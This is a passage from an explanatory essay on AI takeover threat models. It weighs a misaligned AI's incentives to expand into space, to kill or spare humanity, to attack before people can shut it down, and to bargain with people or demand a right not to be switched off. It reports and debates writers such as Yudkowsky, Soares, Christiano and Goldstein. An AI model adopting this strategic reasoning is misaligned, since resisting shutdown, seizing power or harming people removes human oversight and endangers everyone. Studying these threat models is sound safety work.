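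A more serious difficulty is that they take A to be one square centimetre, on the grounds that a probe could fold itself up tightly while it coasts. This may be possible for a 5 kg probe, but the 35-tonne probe would have to be a rod 18 km long even if it were solid uranium. The heavier probes would need shielding, which the calculation does not include.

Probes to the farthest galaxies would also have to work after billions of years in space. Shorter hops would help, but Ord (2021) points out in *The Edges of Our Universe* that even a trip between neighbouring groups of galaxies takes millions of years, after which the craft must still be able to brake and build an outpost. These doubts count heavily against the larger numbers in the table, but much less against a slow spread through our own galaxy, where the probes can stop at every star. That spread would still depend on machines that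 can reliably copy themselves.

### The cost of waiting

The expansion of the universe is speeding up and carrying distant galaxies away from us, so nothing that leaves today can reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. Ord puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie inside it. His count is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because he includes fainter galaxies.

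The radius of the reachable region is about 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year each year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses roughly one part in five billion of its volume a year, or about three galaxies. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years would put 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, a delay of 100 million years 2%, and a delay of a billion years 20%. These percentages are nearly the same for any travel speed above 2% of light speed, although slower probes can reach far fewer galaxies.

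Suppose a patient AI values every galaxy equally, whenever it gets there. If people have a 1% chance of defeating it now and a 0.9% chance after it prepares for another year, waiting raises its chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. That gain is worth about five million times what it loses to cosmic expansion in that year. Some writers argue from such figures that an AI would lose very little by sparing humanity. But an AI that gains nothing by waiting has no reason to accept even a small loss.

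But if an AI is impatient and discounts the future by 10% a year, a one-year delay makes everything it was going to get worth 9% less.

| Situation of the AI | Value lost by waiting a month | Value lost by waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, no rivals | 1 part in 60 billion | 1 part in 5 billion |
| Discounts the future by 1% a year | 0.08% | 1% |
| Discounts the future by 10% a year | 0.8% | 9% |
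| Halves the value of the future every year | 6% | 50% |
| Patient, but with a 1% chance each year that a rival takes everything | 0.08% | 1% |

A delay makes the impatient AI lose a larger share of a much smaller total value. At a discount rate of 10% a year, something that arrives in a thousand years is worth less than 10⁻⁴¹ of what it would be worth today, so distant galaxies hardly matter to this AI. It is in a hurry to use the Earth, the asteroids and perhaps the nearest stars. How much it loses from a pause depends on whether the pause delays industry in the solar system, not on how many galaxies become unreachable.

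Even for a patient AI, the size of the loss depends on what it wants. The galaxies it loses by delaying are the farthest ones, which it would have reached last. If it values each extra galaxy less than the one before, the loss is even smaller than one part in five billion. *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* describes mathematician Daniel Vallstrom's argument that advanced AIs would have such diminishing returns and might therefore have no incentive to settle whole galaxies.

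An AI that wants to collect starlight also loses the light that stars give off while it waits. Ord thinks this loss may not matter much, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Dropping matter into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, so a technologically mature AI might have far better sources of energy than starlight.

The calculation also assumes that dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. The measurements available to Ord in 2021 fitted this assumption, but he does not treat it as settled. If the acceleration turned out to be a measurement error, there would be no fixed limit on the number of galaxies within reach, and an AI might lose even less by waiting. If dark energy grew stronger over time, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and an AI would have less time to pursue its goals.

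### Rivals who do not wait

An AI that delays expanding could lose far more to a rival than to cosmic expansion. If two AIs in the solar system have equally fast probes and can each hold whatever they reach first, the one that launches a month earlier gets everything. An AI with a 1% chance each year of losing such a race loses, on average, about 50 million times as much by waiting a year as an AI with no rivals.

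However, a head start matters less over long distances. A probe at 80% of light speed takes 1.25 million years to reach a galaxy a million light years away. A rival that launches a year later will arrive first if its probes are faster by just over one part in a million. The rival's probes would have to travel at about 99% of light speed to beat the same probe to the nearest star. An AI that waits to build better probes could therefore lose the nearby stars but still reach distant galaxies first, unless the AI that takes those stars blocks the way out.

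Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that when two groups of the same species race for the universe and can see each other's actions, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. He also finds that expanding slowly nearby first, then using the resources gained for fast, distant launches, works well. If so, a race gives an AI more reason to start building industry early than to send its first probes to distant galaxies as soon as it can.

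Alien rivals would add much less urgency, unless they were close. Suppose the nearest ones are a billion light years away, and both sides start at the same time, expand at nearly the speed of light and meet halfway. If the AI starts a year late, the border moves half a light year towards it, and it loses about one part in 330 million of its territory. That loss is tiny, though it is 15 times the loss from cosmic expansion alone.

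Even a contented AI might expand very far if it feared rivals. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation might fill the universe with "police probes" merely to stop others, including breakaway groups of its own, from claiming it.

### Control over distant copies

An AI's own probes might become its rivals. The discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* attributes to Daniel Deudney the argument that even a self-sustaining Mars colony would drift away from Earth culturally and escape its control. Ord raises the same concern about civilisations spread over many galaxies, whose values might change so much that something very different replaces them. Distance makes such drift hard to correct, because a probe that leaves now and travels more than 8.2 billion light years can never report back, even at light speed. Only about 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable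 galaxies are closer than that.

Armstrong and Sandberg expect less drift under their plan, because only two or three generations of copies separate the first AI from the last. An AI can also check that a copy's software is identical to its own, whereas human colonists cannot check that their children share their values. But a copy that starts out identical may still change as it learns over millions of years.

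Ivliev expects careful civilisations to limit how often their probes can copy themselves, inspect them locally and keep the power to switch them off. But an order to switch off could take up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so the safeguards would have to work without help from home. An AI that doubts its copies therefore has a reason to test them for a long time before launching any. If it is patient and has no rivals, a thousand years of tests would reduce what it could reach by one part in five million. If a rival were about to launch, it might have to send its copies untested.

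## Why a misaligned AI might kill everyone

An AI could expand without killing anyone, so the conclusion that it would kill everyone needs further premises. Those premises depend on why people would die. The AI might kill them to take power or keep it. They might die as a side effect of its industry. Or the AI might have goals about people that it can best achieve by harming them.

| Why people die | What has to be true | Other living things |
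|---|---|---|
| The AI kills them to take or keep power | People can threaten its plans, it can manage without them, and killing them is safer for it than disarming or watching them | Could mostly survive, because they pose no threat to an AI |
| Its industry makes the Earth unlivable | The industry grows very large on Earth or around the Sun, and the AI won't accept even a small cost to protect people | Nearly all die, apart perhaps from some microbes deep underground |
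| It has goals about people that harming them serves | Training produces such goals, and free, living people are not what satisfies them best | Depends on the goal |

In every case the AI must also be able to overcome human resistance.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The best-known argument that misaligned AI would kill everyone is in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task.

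AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) outlines the argument. Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than by writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will want. Evolution similarly gave humans a taste for sweetness by favouring those who looked for energy-rich food, and we then invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up with a goal that coincided with helpfulness only during training. With more power, it would pursue that goal in ways that have nothing to do with helping anyone.

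A misaligned AI would not have to hate us to kill us. Most people don't hate orangutans, but we destroy their forests because we want the land. In an interview with Greenberg (2025), *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

The book illustrates this with a story about an AI called Sable. According to the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, the story ends with fusion plants multiplying until the Earth is too hot for people but not for factories, rather than with a coordinated strike on humanity. The Spectator adds that the fusion generators copy themselves every hour and that solar cells darken the sky, so crops fail.

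Reviewers mostly dispute the earlier steps. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, and that most things it might do would kill us unless it actively wanted to protect us. But the review leaves open whether training can give an AI acceptable goals. It also criticizes the book for barely defending the assumption that nobody could soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals of its own.

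Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts the comparison with evolution, because no engineer was there to pause evolution, test the results and change course. He thinks the book does not settle how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen in the years before anyone could build such an AI.

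Neither review says much against the last step, from an AI that has won and does not care about people to the death of everyone. The sharpest criticism of that step is older than the book. It appears in the comments on Soares's blog post *But why would the AI kill us?*

### Death as a side effect of industry

Soares asks in a post why an AI completely indifferent to people would not leave them alone. One of his answers is that living things are fuel. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre of the Earth releases about ten times as much energy as that square metre receives from the Sun in a day. Even if that held for the whole planet, burning all life would yield only as much energy as the Sun emits in 0.4 milliseconds.

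Soares anticipates this reply. He says an indifferent AI can use both the Sun and the biosphere, so it will burn the biosphere as long as it gets out more energy than it puts in. But a net gain in energy isn't enough. Machines that harvest forests could be building solar collectors instead, so the harvest has to be worth more than anything else they could do. Harvesting might be worthwhile early on, when the AI has few other sources of energy. The world's living matter holds as much energy as humanity now uses in a few decades.

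An AI could also kill people by blocking sunlight, even if it never touched the forests. Soares argues that if the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth will freeze. Whether it freezes depends on where the waste heat goes. If the collectors orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does and radiate their heat evenly in all directions, about as much energy reaches the Earth as before, but as infrared. The planet might stay fairly warm, but plants can't live on infrared, so they would die and nearly all animals would starve.

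Waste heat from industry on the ground is a nearer danger, because it requires no construction in space. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. The power that a warm body radiates grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If industry released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the temperature would therefore have to rise by a factor of

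2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19,

which would take the average at the surface from 288 K, or 15 °C, to about 342 K, or 69 °C.

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, about one six-thousandth of the dangerous level. Industry of that size would need between twelve and thirteen doublings to reach it, which would take over twelve years at one doubling a year, or about half a day at Sable's rate of one an hour. Solar panels on the ground would add little, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the Earth anyway. The danger comes from nuclear power, or from energy that the AI collects in space and sends down.

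However, an AI that wants enormous amounts of energy could use only a little of it on Earth, even if it let the planet overheat. With a surface at 1,000 K, Earth could radiate only about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. Such an AI would eventually have to put most of its industry elsewhere, so it would overheat the Earth only to grow faster at the start.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Soares's post that he considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a much more important and plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. But he guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. A month's delay would reduce what a patient AI without rivals could reach by about one part in 60 billion.

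So the AI must either give people's survival no weight at all or be in a great hurry. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is that powerful AIs are fighting each other and have to hurry. An AI that grew a couple of days faster could end up with a much larger share of everything, so it might not be able to protect people without falling behind. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay written for a contest on AI risk, also warns that intense conflicts among AIs could leave the Earth uninhabitable.

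Soares replied that he does not expect long fights over resources, because he suspects a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, that AI would soon have no rivals and much less reason to hurry. His argument would then depend almost entirely on the AI being completely indifferent to us.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

People who favour rapid AI development often argue that a superintelligence would leave us alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky answers them by calculating how much sunlight the Earth receives.

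Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with radius R and area πR². At the Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². The Earth's share of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)².

The Earth has a radius R of 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and is d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres from the Sun, so it receives (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would give up that fraction of its energy.

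Yudkowsky compares this with the wealth of the businessman Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but you can't expect him to just because he is rich. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more possible things to spend it on.

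The argument refutes one inference, that the Earth would be safe because the solar system is so large. An AI that always has a use for more energy does slightly worse if it leaves the gap. It needs a reason to accept even a tiny loss, such as wanting something on Earth to survive.

The argument does not settle whether an AI would have such a reason, as Yudkowsky stresses. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. The argument also does not show that an AI would want to enclose the Sun, which requires a goal without limits. If an AI did care about us, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

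The comparison with Arnault also leaves out the difference between giving and taking. He may refuse to send strangers $77, but he would not kill them to get $77. The AI would be taking light that the Earth already receives. Most people think robbing someone is much worse than refusing them a gift, and the law also treats it as worse. To a completely indifferent AI, the difference would matter only where taking was riskier. The analogy therefore fits the AI that Yudkowsky has in mind, but it should not persuade anyone who expects AIs to pick up some human scruples in training.

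### People as makers of a rival AI

Soares has another reason to expect an AI to kill us, which does not depend on energy. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could rival the first even if humanity alone could not. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to catch every attempt, especially since they would try to evade surveillance. Animals can't build AIs, so an AI with only this motive could leave them alone.

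A commenter on Soares's post objected that surveillance by several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people's own bodies use. Even if the guards needed a hundred times as much as those bodies, or 10 kilowatts per person, an AI that controlled the Sun's output would need only a tiny fraction of it.

| Use of energy | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
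|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight for the whole Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 2.2 billion | $77 |
| 10 kilowatts of guards for each person | 8 × 10¹³ | 1 in 5 trillion | 4 cents |
| Human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 1 in 475 trillion | 0.04 cents |

The AI might not have to watch everyone either. Building a powerful AI currently takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a few very complicated factories. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which governments would track those chips. According to The Argument, they reason that nobody can build a superintelligence if every data centre is accounted for. If human inspectors could track the chips, a superintelligence that had seized the factories should be able to do so more easily.

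People might also take a long time to replace what they had lost. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry disappears, but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge isn't written down. If the AI had taken the machines as well, restarting production would take even longer.

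Soares could reply that surveillance has to work forever, whereas the AI only has to kill everyone once. Suppose that disarmed people still have a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival that takes everything. If trying to kill them all carries a 1% risk of defeat, the AI would do better to watch them. If the attempt would fail only one time in a billion, killing them looks better. But an AI that strong would probably also be much better at surveillance. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity.

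This motive is therefore strongest for an AI that is strong enough to kill people but too weak to control them in other ways. Using ten kilowatts to guard each person would take a trivial part of the Sun's output, but it is four times as much energy as humanity uses today, and a new AI could not supply that much. So Christiano thinks weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover, either because they carry out threats meant to make others back down or because they have no other way to be sure of winning.

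### Dependence on human industry

A weak AI, however, depends on human workers for electricity and chips, so it would soon break down if it killed everyone. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI research organisation METR, calls AIs self-sufficient if they could maintain themselves and keep growing in number after every human had died. Machines would have to do the mining, make the chips, run the power plants and repair one another. Cotra thinks AIs would probably need to be self-sufficient to drive humanity extinct.

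Cotra and Lee disagree about when AIs could reach that point. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years, and thinks it may never happen. He had expected sidewalk delivery robots to spread quickly because they already worked well, but six years later they still weren't everywhere. Humanoid robots also lack the human body's sense of touch and durability. Cotra thinks their main weakness is their brains, which are improving. She adds that superintelligent AIs might not need such robots if they could design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

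If Lee is right, an AI that wants to survive has a strong reason to keep human industry going for decades. But this may protect only the people the AI needs. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes the important decisions while people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. He guesses that it would take tens of millions of them, about 1% of the people now alive or fewer. An AI could depend completely on these workers and still let most of humanity die. This would be risky because the workers might refuse to serve an AI that had killed their families, and the disruption could stop the factories the AI needed.

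Dependence on people therefore makes early extinction unlikely, but it doesn't rule out mass death or later extinction. It also weakens the argument that an AI would kill us to prevent a rival. While the AI needs people to make its chips, it can't kill everyone who could build another AI, and once it no longer needs them, it may have easier ways to stop them than killing them.

### Resistance

People would presumably resist, and other AIs might help them. Yudkowsky and Soares think we would lose for the same reason that any human loses at chess to Stockfish, whose win we can predict without being able to predict its moves. According to AI Frontiers, they argue that even an AI no smarter than a moderately gifted genius would beat us, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than we do and work without breaks.

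The Argument gives the example of a five-year-old who wants to lock a parent in a room so the child can eat ice cream alone. The child will probably fail because they don't know what it would take to keep an adult there.

Both comparisons leave out what each side has at the start. Stockfish begins with as many pieces as its opponent, and would lose to an ordinary player if it began with only its king. Parents also control the house. A new AI would control very little, while people would control the power stations, factories and armies. Kraus argues more generally that intelligence is not the same as power. He adds that an AI might need a lot of time and experiments to invent decisive new technology, and that by then there could be billions of other capable AIs, some of which might oppose it.

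Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those AIs on their side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Kraus thinks that giving AIs suitable goals may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, and that even imperfect success could prevent most of the AIs from joining together. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* notes that even the proponents of *AI 2027*, a scenario that it calls relatively extreme, expect several competing AIs to become more capable over years. Progress at that pace would give people many chances to catch the AIs misbehaving.

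Human resistance makes an AI takeover less likely to succeed, but it can also make one deadlier. An AI has a strong reason to attack people who might soon shut it down, and little reason to attack people who cannot hurt it.

### Goals that concern people

Some misaligned AIs might have goals that are about people but not good for them. Training uses human writing and human approval, so it could easily produce such goals. For example, AI Frontiers describes an AI that learns to want people to express happiness and drugs them once it has the power. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an AI that has learned to value smiles instead of happiness takes control and forces everyone to smile forever. According to the essay, an AI that only wanted paperclips would have no interest in torturing anyone, but one with a more human-like mind might.

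Yudkowsky and Soares give further examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from their book's online supplement. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might first change people to suit its tastes, just as someone who loves nature might still want to alter mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to give people whatever they asked for might destroy humanity because somebody asked it to. Another AI might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

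These goals are a weaker reason to expect extinction than they may seem, because most of them require living people. Drugging, altering or locking up the population would be terrible, but it would not be extinction. People would die out only if something else satisfied the AI's goal better. If the AI wants smiles, it may need fewer resources to make artificial faces than to feed people. Christiano also mentions simpler possibilities, such as an AI that wants to turn Earth specifically into a giant data centre, or one that just doesn't like us.

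Part of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Redwood Research's count of the dead includes people whom an AI has drastically rewired without their consent, and Soares says in replies to comments that he would not consider humanity to have survived if an AI replaced it with an improved imitation. Someone who counts only physical deaths would call some of these futures disempowerment.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer their examples as illustrations and expect AIs not to care about us even in these distorted ways. But Christiano argues that an AI would gain so little by killing people that even a very slight preference for or against them could determine whether they live.

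## Why a misaligned AI might let people live

A misaligned AI might keep people alive because it cares about them slightly, because they are useful, because it would lose less by making a deal than by fighting, or because somebody else would reward it for sparing them. How strong each reason is depends largely on how much the AI would have to give up to spare people.

### A very small amount of kindness

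Christiano guesses that killing everyone would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of that is $100 and a billionth is $100,000. He thinks people together would willingly spend more than $100 a year on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods that they are fairly sure do not exist.

Christiano defines kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would use to help weaker existing agents get what they want. He estimates that human kindness is above one part in a million. If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, an AI with a thousandth of our kindness would do it.

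He also thinks this much kindness could easily survive in an AI by accident. Human preferences are messy, and there was little selection pressure against a faint concern for strangers and animals that took almost no resources to act on. Training might leave a similar concern in an AI. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that a goal with a hundred parts probably has one part without a limit. If each part had an independent 1% chance of containing some kindness, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The 1% is invented, and parts that come from the same training are hardly independent, but a messy goal still has more chances to include some kindness.

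Yudkowsky objects that human kindness came from peculiar accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, were not clever enough to keep exact accounts of them, lived mostly among allies, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place, whereas an AI has no such history. Christiano answers that a list of ten accidents, each of which adds a little kindness, makes kindness look common, because other minds will have accidents of their own. He adds that AIs learn by imitating people, many of them kind, and that developers reward them for treating people well. He concedes that an AI would eventually stop being kind if training kept punishing kindness.

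Humans are the only example we have of a mind that is slightly kind to weaker beings, and their record is mixed. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that factory farming is legal and common, and that many consumers will pay very little to prevent animals from suffering. This is compatible with Christiano's argument, because people would notice losing cheap meat but not a billionth of their income. But it does mean that slight kindness fails when it requires a larger sacrifice.

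Letting people live could require an AI to give up much more than Christiano's figures suggest, because they describe the long run, when the AI has the solar system or more. At the start it has only the Earth, where farming takes up about a third of the land. If the AI discounts the future by 10% a year and delays its industry by a month to keep the planet livable, it loses 0.8% of everything it values, which is eight million times a billionth. An AI that is racing a rival could lose even more. Kindness that would lead a patient AI with no rivals to spare us might therefore not be enough if the AI is impatient or has a rival.

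Soares argues instead that there are many ways to care about people, and most of them would not leave us living as we wish. For example, an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that understand friendship. Similarly, an AI that cared about us a little might prefer to use its resources for something other than giving us what we want.

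Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, adds that an AI's idea of kindness could change as the AI thought about it. The AI might decide to be kind to some ideal version of a human rather than to actual people. He speculates that for a language model, this ideal might be a mind that is even better than we are at producing internet text.

Christiano replies that ordinary people try something else when they find that a creature hates their help. An AI could notice that we don't want to die without working out our deepest wishes. This exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI would warp existing people to its taste rather than kill them.

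Christiano's argument about survival is stronger than Soares's, since keeping people alive is much easier to get right than giving them a good life. But if Soares is right about the ways an AI might care about people, humans could survive and still be disempowered. Christiano's argument also makes survival depend on small details of the AI's preferences that nobody can yet predict.

### Trade and the cost of keeping people

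An AI that doesn't care about people might still find them useful. According to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a country that is better at making everything still gains by trading with one that is worse at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
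| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 30 of each without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Working time if they trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9 hours. It sends half the buns to Sylvania, which spends 45 hours making 45 hot dogs and sends 15 of them back. Each country gets its 30 buns and 30 hot dogs and works less than it would without trade. Trade helps because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it needs for one hot dog, whereas Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both therefore gain at a price of two buns per hot dog.

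Salib and Goldstein apply the same reasoning to AIs. Even if AIs become better than people at every valuable task, their time may be so valuable that they would rather leave the less important tasks to us. This could keep human work useful for longer than many people expect.

But the law of comparative advantage assumes that both countries will go on existing whatever they produce. Yudkowsky points out that horses still went to the glue factory when cars arrived. Suppose a horse costs $15 a day to feed and stable, and a day's ploughing is worth $40. If a tractor can then do the same work for $5, the farmer won't spend $15 on the horse to save $5 on the tractor. He would use the horse only if it cost him less than $5 a day. The horse can still do useful work, but that work is now worth less than its upkeep.

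A misaligned AI could end up losing by feeding people, however sensibly it divided work between them and machines. A human body uses 100 watts, which must come from food. If crops turn 1% of sunlight into food and solar panels turn 20% into electricity, the land that feeds one person could supply 2,000 watts of electricity instead. If a machine could do that person's job on 500 watts, the AI could replace the person with four machines.

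Trade also has to be more profitable than theft. Freedonia saves one hour by trading. If it could save five hours by seizing Sylvania's land, and fighting the war took two, it would do better to invade. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who did not always find the inhabitants' labour more profitable than the land they lived on.

The comparison with horses leaves out that people, unlike horses, own nearly all the world's land and factories. They could live on the rent even if nobody wanted their labour, as many retired people live on their savings. But ownership would protect them only if the AI respected it or somebody could make it do so.

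### When a deal beats a fight

An AI might respect what people own because taking it by force would take a lot of resources. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) examines this possibility with a model political scientists use to explain why most conflicts do not end in war.

Two sides, A and B, are in conflict over resources with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, but the war destroys a fraction d of the resources. On average A gets p(1 − d) from a war and B gets (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, which is less than the whole, so the sides could divide the resources peacefully and both be better off. A deal that gives A a share x is better than war for both when

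p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

If A has a 50% chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, A prefers any share above 40% to war, and B prefers any deal that leaves A less than 60%. The range of possible deals is always as wide as the share that war would destroy.

A stronger AI would offer people less.

| AI's chance of winning | Share the war would destroy | Least people should accept | Most the AI should offer |
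|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 99.9999% | 1 millionth | 1 millionth | 2 millionths |

Whether people could live on two millionths depends on what the two sides are dividing. Two millionths of the Sun's output is over 4,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but the same share of the Earth's land is about 300 square kilometres, a little less than Malta. Goldstein sets aside AIs that are dramatically stronger than humanity, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. He compares such a conflict to people stepping on ant-hills, which models of this kind don't cover.

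Even when the sides are more equal, a deal can fail if they disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, people think they have a 60% chance, and a war would destroy 20% of the resources. The AI would need at least 56% of the resources to prefer a deal, and people would need at least 48%. That adds up to 104%, so no split would satisfy both.

Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually likely. The two sides would never have fought before, and nobody can judge from a multiple-choice test score how well an AI would do in a war. People may also assume that AIs will always be docile servants, and so see nothing to negotiate about. Each side has a reason to bluff. The AI could demonstrate its strength, but if it revealed the security hole it planned to use, people would close it.

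A deal can also fail because one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose people have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year, and a war in either year would destroy 20% of everything at stake. If people attack now, they can expect 64% of everything from then on. If they wait, the AI can expect 72% from a war next year, so it will have no reason to leave them more than 28%. The AI can promise them half forever, but people have no way to hold it to that promise once it is stronger. People therefore have a reason to attack now, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack first.

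Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason, to stop Iraq from getting a weapon that would change the balance of power. Goldstein worries that AIs could gain abilities much more suddenly than countries do, for instance by improving themselves, which would leave less room for repeated bargaining than a steady shift in power. He therefore suggests limiting how much AIs improve, which would also give people time to measure the AIs' abilities.

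Carrying out some bargains changes the balance of power. If an AI lets people install an off switch in return for land, the switch weakens the AI, and people may then take the land back. Likewise, if people let the AI improve itself as part of a bargain, it becomes stronger and may then go back on its promises.

A war would not have to be one of extermination either. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back if it is confident that the other will. Human armies settle on obvious limits, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. But an AI may have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return for the safety of their own. Goldstein suggests giving AIs physical territory so that the two sides have more in common.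 This would help only if the AI valued the territory, and it might not if it could keep copies of itself elsewhere.

### Letting AIs own property

Salib and Goldstein think the law could make peace more attractive. They begin with a game in which people and an AI each decide whether to attack.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
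| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein argue that present law would push people and AIs into it, because an AI is its developer's property. A company can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and has a commercial reason to do so, which means an AI that expects this has little to lose by fighting.

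One possible solution is to give AIs a right not to be switched off, but it is fragile. In the model, people would go on using the AI for their own purposes but leave it 1,500 of the 5,000 they would otherwise take. The AI would prefer 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people would prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they get from mutual peace. If there were only 3,999 to divide, no split would work, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000. The AI also has reason to doubt that people would keep their promise, since they would have more if they left it nothing.

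Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. An AI might cure a deadly cancer in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Both sides would gain, so both would have a reason to keep trading. Courts can also enforce small contracts, but they could not enforce a promise not to exterminate the other side, because no victims would survive to sue.

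Trade might help. Suppose peace brings each side an extra 300 a year from trade, and any attack ends the trade. Apart from trade, attacking a peaceful opponent brings 2,000 more than leaving it alone, but seven years of trade bring 2,100. Trade would therefore make peace the better choice for a side that trusts the other to keep it. The danger would remain, because a side that expects an attack still does better to fight for 1,000 than to get nothing.

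The proposal is designed for AIs of roughly human ability. Salib and Goldstein accept that a much stronger AI might need nothing from people and face no risk in destroying them. By then no court could enforce a judgment against it, and if machines could do all our work more cheaply, the 300 a year from trade might have fallen to nothing. An AI that expects this may trade peacefully only until it is strong enough to stop. Legal rights could still prevent an early war, which would give people more time to find a lasting solution.

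AIs may find it easier to make deals with one another. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans cannot. People might well be left out of these deals but could still benefit, because AIs that settled their differences peacefully would have less reason to hurry in ways that harm us.

### Comparisons with other species

Many strong and weak creatures live side by side in nature. Salib and Goldstein mention small fish that safely swim into the mouths of predators and eat the debris on their teeth. Other animals avoid one another by feeding at different times or in different places, and most species have nothing to do with each other. Someone might conclude from this that a powerful AI would probably leave us alone too.

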